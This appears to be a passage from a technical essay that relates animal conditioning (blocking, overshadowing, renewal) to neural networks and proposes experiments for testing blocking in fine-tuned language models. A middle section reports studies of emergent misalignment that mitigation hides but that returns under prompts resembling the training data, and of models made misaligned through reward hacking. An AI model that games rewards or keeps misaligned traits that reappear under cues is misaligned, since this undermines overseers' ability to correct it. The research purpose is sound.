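Blocking is harder to reverse. In *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS* (a CS is a cue), Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller (1999) gave rats 200 extinction trials with the blocking cue. This weakened blocking when trials with the blocking cue alone and trials with both cues had been mixed in a single phase, but not when they had been given in two phases, as in Kamin's design. Two-phase blocking also weakened after 800 extinction trials.

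Other laboratories found no recovery. In seven experiments with rats and food, Peter Holland (1999) extinguished the blocking or overshadowing cue, and responding to the other cue either stayed the same or fell. Rauhut, McPhee and Ayres (1999) also found no recovery. Schachtman, Kasprow and colleagues (1992) found none in rats that learned to avoid a taste, although Schachtman had helped to demonstrate recovery in 1985.

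Denniston and colleagues suggest that Holland's rats responded weakly to X because X alone differed from the compound. If so, extinguishing A would remove some of the response that carried over to X. They acknowledge that their own experiments did not control for this effect either, but it would have reduced the recovery they found.

Some experiments may have failed to find recovery because they used too few extinction trials. *The fate of redundant cues* reports no recovery after 56 trials, and notes that more may have been needed. However, the comparator hypothesis does not explain why an animal should need hundreds of trials, particularly if the response to A disappears much sooner.

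### Learning about a cue that is absent

Recovery is strong evidence against the original Rescorla-Wagner equation, but the animal might still have learned little about X during training and revised its estimate of X later, while A was being extinguished.

Van Hamme and Wasserman proposed a rule of this kind in 1994, in which an absent cue has a negative learning rate on trials when a cue it was trained with appears. Suppose overshadowing leaves A at 0.8 and X at 0.2, with a learning rate of 0.4 for A and −0.05 for the absent X. The first extinction trial with A produces an error of −0.8, so X gains 0.04. By the time A reaches zero, X has risen to 0.3.

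The same rule produces backward blocking, in which training with A alone after the compound weakens X. If A is paired with the outcome instead of presented without it, the errors are positive, and X's strength falls from 0.2 to 0.175.

Backward blocking is common when people judge causes, but early experiments with animals did not find it. Denniston, Miller and Matute (1996), in *Biological Significance as a Determinant of Cue Competition*, suspected that this was because animals receive real food or shocks, while people usually read about imaginary patients. They therefore trained rats with sounds that signaled only a flashing light, then paired the light with shock. Backward blocking appeared with sounds of moderate loudness but not with loud ones. In a second experiment, it disappeared if the rats had learned to fear the light before the sounds were paired with it. Cues that already matter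 to an animal therefore seem to resist later revision.

#### The Bayesian account

Dayan and Kakade (2001), in *Explaining Away in Weight Space*, derived backward blocking from the statistics of uncertainty. Their learner uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating quantities that may change over time. The learner tracks its best estimate of each cue's strength, how uncertain each estimate is, and how errors in different estimates are correlated.

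Suppose a light and a sound together bring a reward of 1. The learner knows that their strengths add up to 1, but not how much each contributes. Its best guess is 0.5 each. If the light is worth more than 0.5, the sound must be worth less than 0.5 by the same amount, so the errors in the two estimates are negatively correlated.

When the light then appears alone, the learner updates both estimates:

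change in estimate = gain × prediction error

If observations contain no noise, the gain for the light is 1. The gain for the absent sound is the covariance between the two strengths divided by the variance of the light's strength. If the learner starts with a variance of 1 for each strength, the compound trial leaves each with a variance of 0.5 and the pair with a covariance of −0.5, so the gain for the sound is −1.

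| Second phase | Prediction error | Light afterwards | Sound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light alone with reward | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Light alone without reward | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is backward blocking and the second is recovery from overshadowing. In both cases the learner draws a conclusion about the sound from new evidence about the light, which explains the result without assuming that an existing link goes unexpressed.

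After ordinary blocking, the learner has less reason to revise its estimate of the sound. If it is certain that the light is worth 1, the compound trial shows that the sound is worth 0. If the reward later stopped, the learner would infer that the light had changed and would learn nothing about the sound. Dayan and Kakade's full model allows strengths to drift over time, so some uncertainty remains and recovery is possible. Having less reason to revise might help explain why blocking is harder to reverse than overshadowing.

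In 1992 Richard Sutton proposed a simpler version that tracked the uncertainty of each strength separately and ignored the correlations between them, so it cannot produce backward blocking. The Adam optimiser has the same limitation, because it keeps separate running averages for each weight. In a linear model it will not revise the weight of an absent feature, apart from a brief carry-over of earlier updates. An optimiser that tracked correlations between weights could revise it, as the least-squares attention layer in Qiao's analysis can.

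However, backward blocking does not prove that a learner tracks uncertainty. *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* found the effect in people and concluded that the Kalman filter and Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule can both explain it. A model that only compares how often events occur may explain it too.

### Renewal

Extinction can also leave a response learned but not expressed. Suppose a rat learns in one chamber that a tone predicts shock. Experimenters then extinguish its fear in a second chamber with a different floor, walls and smell. When the rat returns to the first chamber, it fears the tone again. Psychologists call this renewal, and *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that researchers have reported it in people, rodents and pigeons.

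*Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* explains that fear can also return outside the original chamber, either in a third chamber or in a new one after training and extinction both took place in the first. Extinction therefore seems to suppress the original expectation mainly in the setting where it happened. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* points out that, as a result, exposure therapy becomes less effective when a patient's surroundings change.

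The Rescorla-Wagner equation can produce some renewal if the chamber counts as a cue. For example, the tone and the first chamber might each end training with a strength of 0.5. In the second chamber, which starts at 0, the tone without shock then produces an error of −0.5. The tone and the second chamber share this loss equally and end at 0.25 and −0.25. Back in the first chamber, the tone and the chamber together evoke a response of 0.75. If extinction had taken place there instead, both would have ended at 0.

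But rats also spend long periods in each chamber with neither tone nor shock. If the equation includes enough of these periods, each chamber's associative strength returns to 0. The fear then depends on the tone alone, so thorough extinction removes it in every chamber, and the equation predicts no renewal.

### Suppressed features in image classifiers

The last layer of an image classifier turns the features computed by earlier layers into a score for each label. If a classifier ignores a feature, the earlier layers may not represent it, or the last layer may give it too little weight.

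Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson distinguished these possibilities in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained classifiers on data with a misleading shortcut, such as photographs in which the background usually matched the kind of bird. They then froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer on a small set of pictures in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The retrained classifiers did about as well on the hardest groups of pictures as classifiers trained with specialised methods. The frozen layers must therefore have represented the birds well enough for classification, even though the original classifier relied too much on the background.

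Later in 2022, Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary training produced features about as useful as those from specialised methods, and that architecture and pretraining mattered more. This suggests that a network may represent a suppressed feature because it learned the feature in pretraining, before any competition began. In 2023, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on medical images and found that classifiers could still depend on shortcuts after retraining.

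In conditioning terms, last-layer retraining shows that the network can perceive X, just as Kamin showed that his rats noticed the light. The comparator hypothesis makes the stronger claim that the animal has already linked X to the outcome. Retraining cannot confirm that a network had already formed this link, because it uses new labelled examples to build the link in the last layer.

Competition can affect earlier layers as well. Hermann and Lampinen found that shape became harder to decode from some layers after a network had learned to rely on colour.

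### Suppressed traits in language models

Several studies in 2026 asked whether traits that fine-tuning had apparently suppressed were still available. Dubiński and colleagues tested three common ways to prevent emergent misalignment, which are mixing bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They asked each model a standard set of questions, then repeated the questions with a system prompt that resembled the training data or restored the inoculation prompt. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned:

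| Prevention method | Model | Standard questions | With a reminder of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Close to 0% | 0.41% |
| Inoculation against a Hitler persona | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment. Mixing in harmless examples hid it particularly well. When insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 25.0% of its answers were misaligned with the reminder. In an earlier study, training only on insecure code had produced rates of 20% without the reminder and 65% with it, so the harmless examples reduced misalignment in both cases.

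For some individual questions, the rate of misalignment with the reminder rose and then fell as the share of insecure code increased. Simple addition of associative strengths gives no reason to expect the fall.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. When they used the prompt again in testing, 18.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was only 3.1% when the training answers included the reasoning behind each falsehood. The reasoning may have acted as a further inoculation by giving each false answer an innocent explanation. Part of the improvement must have another cause, because the rate also fell, to 6.3%, when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the empty markers around it.

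The closest parallel to renewal comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models became broadly misaligned through reward hacking. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models carried out tasks as agents. As with the rats, the trait persisted outside the setting where the corrective training took place.

#### Which prompts bring a trait back?

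In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied why some prompts restore a suppressed trait and others do not. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice with an inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time when they restored the inoculation prompt.

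The researchers then tried a range of other prompts. For each one, they recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to answer and compared this with the average activity produced by the training examples. They also measured how similar the wording and meaning of each prompt were to those of the inoculation prompt. In another experiment, the inoculated trait was writing in capital letters. The table shows the rank correlation between each kind of similarity and how strongly the trait returned:

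| Trait | Model size (weights) | Similarity of internal activity | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably failed for capital letters because a prompt that forbids capitals uses mostly the same words as one that requests them. The results suggest that Pearce's similarity formula should count the elements of a prompt as the model represents them, rather than its words.

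The comparison somewhat favours internal activity, because Kwon and colleagues reported the layer with the highest correlation. The results are also only correlations. To show that the internal state causes the trait to return, an experimenter would have to change that state without changing the prompt.

#### A boundary that leaks

An invented word that no ordinary prompt contains might avoid accidental reminders. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tested this on a model with 120 billion weights. The model first learned the word's meaning from synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehaved only in a special context. The word then served as the inoculation prompt when the model was fine-tuned on risky advice.

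Without the word, the model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers to new questions of the same kind and averaged 17% on broader tests of misalignment. A model fine-tuned with the same prompts but without the special documents scored 49% and 41%, so the prompt's wording alone did not suppress the trait.

The researchers next used three prompts that used ordinary language, without the new word, to hint at a special context. Risky advice rose to 38–51%, and broader misalignment to 27–37%. The most effective hint restored most or all of the difference between the two models. The hints had no effect before the risky-advice training, so they did not simply work as requests to misbehave.

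### Why a returning trait differs from recovery

These experiments show that the models had stored the suppressed traits, but they do not support the comparator hypothesis over the Rescorla-Wagner equation. Matzel and colleagues' rats feared X by itself after they had stopped fearing its competitor, A. Using a prompt that resembles the training prompt is almost the reverse of that test, because it brings A back, and every theory of cue competition predicts a strong response to A.

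Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar division. They argue that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its behaviour in particular contexts, and that the prevention methods mainly reduce the change in general tendencies. In Rescorla-Wagner terms, the contextual cues hold most of the associative strength and the general tendency holds little. A standard test fails to detect the trait only because it omits those cues.

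To distinguish the theories, an experimenter must change A after joint training and then test X alone:

| Account | X after weakening A | X after strengthening A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, unrelated features | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Plain gradient descent, overlapping features | Lower | Higher |
| Comparator hypothesis | Higher | Lower |
| Kalman filter | Higher | Lower |

The second row follows from the linear model of similar cues. After joint training, A and X each evoke a response of 0.5. Removing the response to A also lowers the response to X to (1 − s)/2, where s is the similarity between A and X. If s is 0.2, the response to X falls to 0.4. A rise in the response to X would therefore be hard to explain by plain gradient descent, unless the network represents the two features as partly opposite.

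There is little reason to expect a comparator in a neural network. X would have to activate a representation of A, and the network would then have to subtract A's prediction from its own output. Supervised fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the response, so it does not directly train a model to predict one part of the prompt from another. Pretraining does, but the subtraction would still need an explanation.

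Networks also allow a test that is impractical in rats. If the response to X is weak because X evokes A, suppressing the internal representation of A while the network processes X should restore the response without further training. If the response stays weak, a comparator is probably not responsible.

#### Tests on networks so far

Researchers have most often used probing, either with decoders or by retraining the last layer, to test whether a network represents a feature. Kwon and colleagues came closest to probing an inoculated trait, but they compared measurements between situations instead of looking for a hidden link.

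Relearning speed is a more direct test. Kamin used it to show that his blocked rats had learned a little about the light. The equivalent test for a blocked network is to fine-tune it on X alone and compare its progress with that of a network that has never seen X paired with the target. Researchers use similar tests to check whether a model has lost knowledge they tried to remove, but the studies of inoculation have mostly examined which prompts bring a trait back. Faster relearning would still be ambiguous, because joint training might have improved the network's representation of X without linking it to the target.

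No one seems to have run the decisive test, weakening the competitor, on networks yet. Inoculation is poorly suited to it because X is the model's general tendency to show a trait, and that tendency is present with every prompt. Training the model to behave well under the inoculation prompt would therefore weaken X as well as the prompt's effect. The test needs a competitor that can appear without X, such as a digit in a picture that may or may not also show a vehicle (X).

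## How to test for blocking in a fine-tuned model

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a fine-tuned language model for blocking with the full set of groups that psychologists use. Qiao came closest, but studied associations that small models formed while reading a prompt. Tan and colleagues' Alice and Bob experiment used fine-tuning, but it compared two personas and had no group that first learned about an unrelated cue.

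The full design needs two prompt cues and one behaviour that is easy to detect. Cue A could be a line in the system prompt such as "The desk lamp is green", and cue X could be "The meeting is on the third floor". The behaviour could be starting the answer with "Indeed". Neither line is obviously connected to that word, so any association must come mainly from the fine-tuning.

Each prompt should also contain a few other irrelevant lines, drawn at random from a large set, and any cue should replace one of them. Otherwise the model could learn that a note of any kind signals "Indeed". In every phase, half of the examples should contain neither cue and rarely show the behaviour, to keep the model's baseline rate of saying "Indeed" low.

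### Four groups

| Group | First phase | Second phase | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A, then "Indeed" | A and X, then "Indeed" | Measures learning about X when A already predicts the behaviour |
| Unrelated cue | B, then "Indeed" | A and X, then "Indeed" | Rules out a general effect of earlier training |
| Compound only | None | A and X, then "Indeed" | Reveals any general effect of earlier training |
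| Target alone | None | X, then "Indeed" | Rules out the possibility that X is too hard to learn |

All four groups train on X equally often and are tested on X without A. Blocking has occurred if the first group responds more weakly to X than the second. Comparing the last two groups measures overshadowing, because they differ only in whether A accompanies X during training.

The unrelated cue, B, matters because almost any fine-tuning can change how a model responds to prompts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) fine-tuned a base model with no chat training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, the model then began to abandon correct answers when the prompt contained a cue such as a suggested answer. A model that skips the first phase is therefore a poor control for one that has already been fine-tuned.

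Showing the control model the behaviour without any cue in the first phase would strengthen its general tendency to produce that behaviour. Maes and colleagues note a similar problem in some animal experiments, where control animals given food or shocks without a signal respond more at test than animals trained only on the compound. One possible reason is that they have learned to expect the outcome in the test chamber.

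The unrelated-cue group has a possible flaw too, because learning about both B and A might make a learner more likely to respond to any new cue, including X, than learning about A alone. Taylor and colleagues checked this in 2008 by leaving X out of training. Rats trained with B and then A responded to X no more than rats trained only with A. The same check on a language model needs two extra groups.

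The target-alone group helps to interpret a test in which neither of the other groups responds to the target. In Maes and colleagues' last experiment, neither group responded to X at test. When the researchers then paired X alone with food for a day, the rats began to respond to it. This showed that the rats could learn about X, so Maes and colleagues concluded that A had overshadowed it equally in both groups.

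*Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, a study of crickets, used two control groups. Crickets in the blocking group showed less preference for an odour than crickets trained only on the compound, and less than crickets that had first received the other cue and the reward separately. Because both comparisons gave the same result, the apparent blocking is less likely to be an artefact of either control.

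### Many cue pairs in one model

In a within-subject design, the same learner is tested on both the blocked cue and its control. McNally and Cole first trained rats to expect a mild shock after cue A. They then gave the shock after A and X presented together, and also after two new cues, C and Y, presented together. The rats later froze less in response to X, the blocked cue, than to Y, the control.

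For a language model, an experimenter could write 40 cue lines and arrange them in 20 pairs. In the first phase, the model trains on one cue from each of ten pairs. In the second phase, it trains on all 20 pairs in random order. The partners of the ten familiar cues are the blocked targets, and the corresponding cues in the other ten pairs are the controls. The experimenter then trains a second model with the two sets of pairs swapped, so that an unusually noticeable target cannot favour one condition.

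This design controls for loss of plasticity because the same network learns about both kinds of target at the same time. If the first phase slowed the network's learning in general, it should affect blocked and control targets equally. The design also saves compute, since six models provide 60 blocked and 60 control targets, which would otherwise take 120 fine-tuning runs.

The order of the lines in the prompt also needs balancing. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) studied prompts that hint at an answer and found that a cue's position seemed to matter more than its phrasing. Each target should therefore come before its partner in half of the examples and after it in the other half.

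The main risk is that training on one pair affects another. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, faced this problem when they ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run, on models with up to 2.7 billion weights. They call experiments independent if each one's results have the same distribution whether or not the others take place. To test this in advance, they took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on one experiment's data, and measured the outcomes of all ten. They repeated this for each of the other experiments.

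Bordt and Pawelczyk found no sign of dependence among their ten experiments, but the same test detected it between standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science test, raised accuracy on the related ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They advise caution when experiments target similar behaviours, and 20 cue pairs that all lead to "Indeed" are an extreme case. An experimenter should therefore train briefly on one pair and measure the response to all the others. If the effect spreads to many of them, each pair could be given its own opening word.

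### Choosing the training conditions

#### Matching the cues

The experimenter can measure a cue's salience by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on that cue alone and counting the updates needed to reach a set level of response. In Kamin's apparatus, the light and the loud noise each needed about eight pairings with shock. Seraganian points out that Kamin's cues were also independent, meaning learning about one hardly changed how fast rats later learned about the other.

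Cues that seem independent can be related in unexpected ways. Seraganian describes dogs that learned to lift a paw for a pulsing tone but not for a steady one, and then immediately did so for a pulsing light but not for a steady one. Two prompt lines about different subjects might likewise share a format, such as capital letters or a date, that lets learning about one carry over to the other.

Each blocked target also needs a control of equal salience. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, simulated McNally and Cole's design, then doubled the salience of both X and Y. With their settings, the Rescorla-Wagner equation gives these strengths at the end of the second phase:

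| Salience of X and Y | Blocked cue, X | Control cue, Y | Blocking index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.075 | 0.191 | 0.61 |
| Doubled | 0.134 | 0.341 | 0.61 |

The index does not change. But an experimenter who compared the more salient X with the less salient Y would get an index of only 0.30 and might conclude that salient cues resist blocking.

#### The first phase

The length of the first phase should depend on what the model has learned rather than on a fixed number of examples. The cricket researchers gave one first-phase trial with the odour but four with the visual pattern, because crickets learn about odours more readily. The experimenter should test several lengths, because error correction predicts how the blocking index should rise as A gets stronger. Sanderson and colleagues found that blocking in mice can keep growing after performance has levelled off, so the experimenter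 should track the probability of the behaviour and not just whether it occurs.

An experimenter might mix some first-phase examples into the second phase to keep the model from forgetting A, but these reminders can suppress X even without a first phase, as in shuffled training. An experimenter who uses them should add a control group that learns about B in the first phase and then receives the same reminders of A. The reminders may be unnecessary, since every compound example already pairs A with the behaviour. Testing A at several points would show whether the model is forgetting it.

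#### The second phase

Lengthening the second phase should slowly lower the blocking index under cross-entropy but leave it unchanged under squared error. The evidence from animals is mixed. Tripling the number of compound trials did not overcome blocking in Kamin's rats, but *Cortico-Hippocampal Computational Modeling Using Quantum Neural Networks to Simulate Classical Conditioning Paradigms* cites experiments in which a longer compound phase eliminated it.

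Blocking can also take time to appear. *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues* included daily test trials with X and Y from the ninth session on, and found blocking only towards the end of the compound phase, in the group that had control over the training trials. Each unrewarded test trial can weaken an animal's response, but testing a saved copy of a language model does not change it. An experimenter can therefore plot the whole course of blocking from the first update.

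#### The optimiser and the number of runs

Because Adam should weaken blocking under cross-entropy loss, the experiment should compare it with plain gradient descent. Adam's running averages should be reset before the second phase, and the groups should train for the same number of updates. The experiment should also check that the result holds at nearby learning rates. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* repeated its tests on models trained at rates one step above and below the chosen rate.

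Results can vary considerably between training runs that differ only in random seed. Qiao's one-layer and two-layer models showed almost the same average advantage for DeltaNet over the contiguity rule, 0.240 and 0.232. But the 95% confidence interval was 0.222 to 0.257 for one layer and 0.031 to 0.433 for two. For the same variation between runs, ten seeds give an interval about three and a half times narrower than three seeds do.

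The experimenter should count each training run, rather than each cue pair, as an independent result, because all the pairs in one model share the same run. An experiment that tests twenty pairs in each of three separately trained models has three independent results.

Small effects take far more data to detect. In the allergy task reported in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, the average difference between blocked and control foods was only 0.15 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the experiment in the paper had 200.

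### Measuring the response

Recording only whether the model says "Indeed" discards most of the information that the word's log-odds preserve. Log-odds also suit the theory, because they add across cues in a linear model trained with cross-entropy.

The experimenter should measure the trained behaviour at the point in the answer where it appeared during training. In Sanderson and colleagues' mice, a light blocked learning about a noise, but the difference from control mice was clear only in the last six seconds of the ten-second noise, as food delivery approached. Averaging a score over a model's whole answer could similarly dilute an effect confined to the first word.

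Blocking is hard to detect when the control response is close to its maximum. In one set of Qiao's models, the control scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on a measure that cannot exceed 1. The blocking index was only 0.010 on that measure, but 0.365 inside the attention layers. Across 24 models, the closer the control was to the maximum, the less blocking the measure detected (r = −0.90).

Sanderson and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier animal experiment. A tone and a light together already produced as much fear as the test could measure, but more pairings with shock still increased the fear of each cue when the experimenters tested it alone.

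Including some exceptions in the training data can keep a language model's probability of showing the behaviour from approaching 1. Suppose the behaviour appears in 90% of the examples with cues and 2% of those without. Cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the model matches these probabilities, which correspond to log-odds of 2.20 and −3.89. The cues can therefore add a total of 6.09 to the log-odds, and this total serves as λ. Learning now has a finite end point, so the blocking index no longer drifts down as it does when the behaviour always follows the cues. The model should see each example only once, or it may memorise the exceptions.

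Each score also needs a baseline from a cue the model has never seen. Qiao's models tended to favour a recent outcome regardless of the cue, and this bias faded over time. Before Qiao corrected for this bias and for the test's position in the prompt, an extinguished association seemed to recover by 8.11%. After both corrections, the largest average recovery was 0.29%.

Finally, the experimenter should test X under several neutral system prompts, with an ordinary irrelevant line in place of A, because one unusual prompt could suppress or revive the behaviour for reasons unrelated to blocking. Removing A also makes the test differ from training, but the difference is the same for the blocking and unrelated-cue groups.

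### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Six models were each trained on 20 cue pairs, with the two sets of pairs swapped in the last three models. The first three columns of numbers show the log-odds of "Indeed", averaged over cues and neutral prompts. The response to each kind of target is its log-odds minus the log-odds for an unseen cue.

| Model | Unseen cue | Blocked targets | Control targets | Blocked response | Control response | Blocking index |
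|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | −3.0 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| 2 | −3.9 | −3.1 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −4.0 | −2.4 | −1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.43 |
| 4 | −4.2 | −3.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.69 |
| 5 | −3.8 | −2.3 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | −4.0 | −2.8 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |

For model 1, the index is 1 − 1.1/3.0, or 0.63. The indices for the six models average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.115, so the standard error is 0.115/√6, or 0.047. With six models, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the average, from 0.48 to 0.72.

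In model 1, the blocked targets produce "Indeed" about 5% of the time and the control targets about 25%. If we counted a cue as learned only when it produced "Indeed" more than half the time, neither set of targets would count as learned, and we would find no blocking.

If the control response were close to zero, small errors in it would greatly change the ratio, making the index unstable. The difference between the two responses, which averages 1.8 here, would then be a safer measure.

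To interpret the index, the experimenter needs to know how strong the A cues were when the second phase began. If they produced the behaviour 66% of the time, which is three quarters of the way from −3.89 to 2.20 in log-odds, additive error correction predicts an index of 0.75. Pearce's model predicts half of that, 0.38, if each cue is half of the pattern. Both predictions lie outside the interval.

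Similarity between the cues could explain the result. In a linear model, if A has reached a fraction V of its full strength and its similarity to X is s, the blocking index is V(1 − s). With V = 0.75 and s = 0.2, the index would be 0.60. The experimenter can check this explanation by testing X just before the second phase. If the similarity is 0.2, X should already produce a fifth of the response that A does.

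### Telling four explanations apart

A weak response to X could come from additive error correction, configural learning as in Pearce's model, loss of plasticity, or masking at test as in the comparator hypothesis. They predict different results in four comparisons:

| Explanation | X in the blocking group, compared with the unrelated-cue group | X in the unrelated-cue group, compared with the compound-only group | X after weakening A | A with an unfamiliar line added |
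|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive error correction | Much weaker | Equal | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Configural learning | Somewhat weaker | Equal | Unchanged | Weaker |
| Loss of plasticity | Equal | Weaker | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Masking at test | Weaker | Equal | Stronger | Unchanged |

Comparing the blocking and unrelated-cue groups distinguishes loss of plasticity from the other three explanations. As a further check, the experimenter could teach an entirely new cue and behaviour to models that had a first phase and models that did not. Of the four explanations, only loss of plasticity predicts that the models with a first phase will learn more slowly.

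Weakening the blocking cue, A, distinguishes masking from both additive error correction and configural learning. With many cue pairs, the experimenter can run this test within one model by training it on half of the A cues without the behaviour and not retraining it on the rest. If masking is the cause, the response should strengthen only for the X cues whose partners were weakened. Under additive error correction, the response to those X cues should stay the same, or weaken if A and X are similar.

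To distinguish additive error correction from configural learning, the experimenter tests cue A after the first phase with a new irrelevant line in place of a familiar one. Only configural learning predicts a weaker response, as it does for an irrelevant prompt added after training.

A weaker response to X may have more than one cause. Suppose the average response to X is 3.0 in the compound-only group, 2.4 in the unrelated-cue group and 1.2 in the blocking group. The drop from 3.0 to 2.4 is a general effect of earlier training, and the drop from 2.4 to 1.2 is due to training on A in particular. Without the unrelated-cue group, the experimenter would attribute the whole drop from 3.0 to 1.2 to blocking and get an index of 0.60 instead of 0.50.
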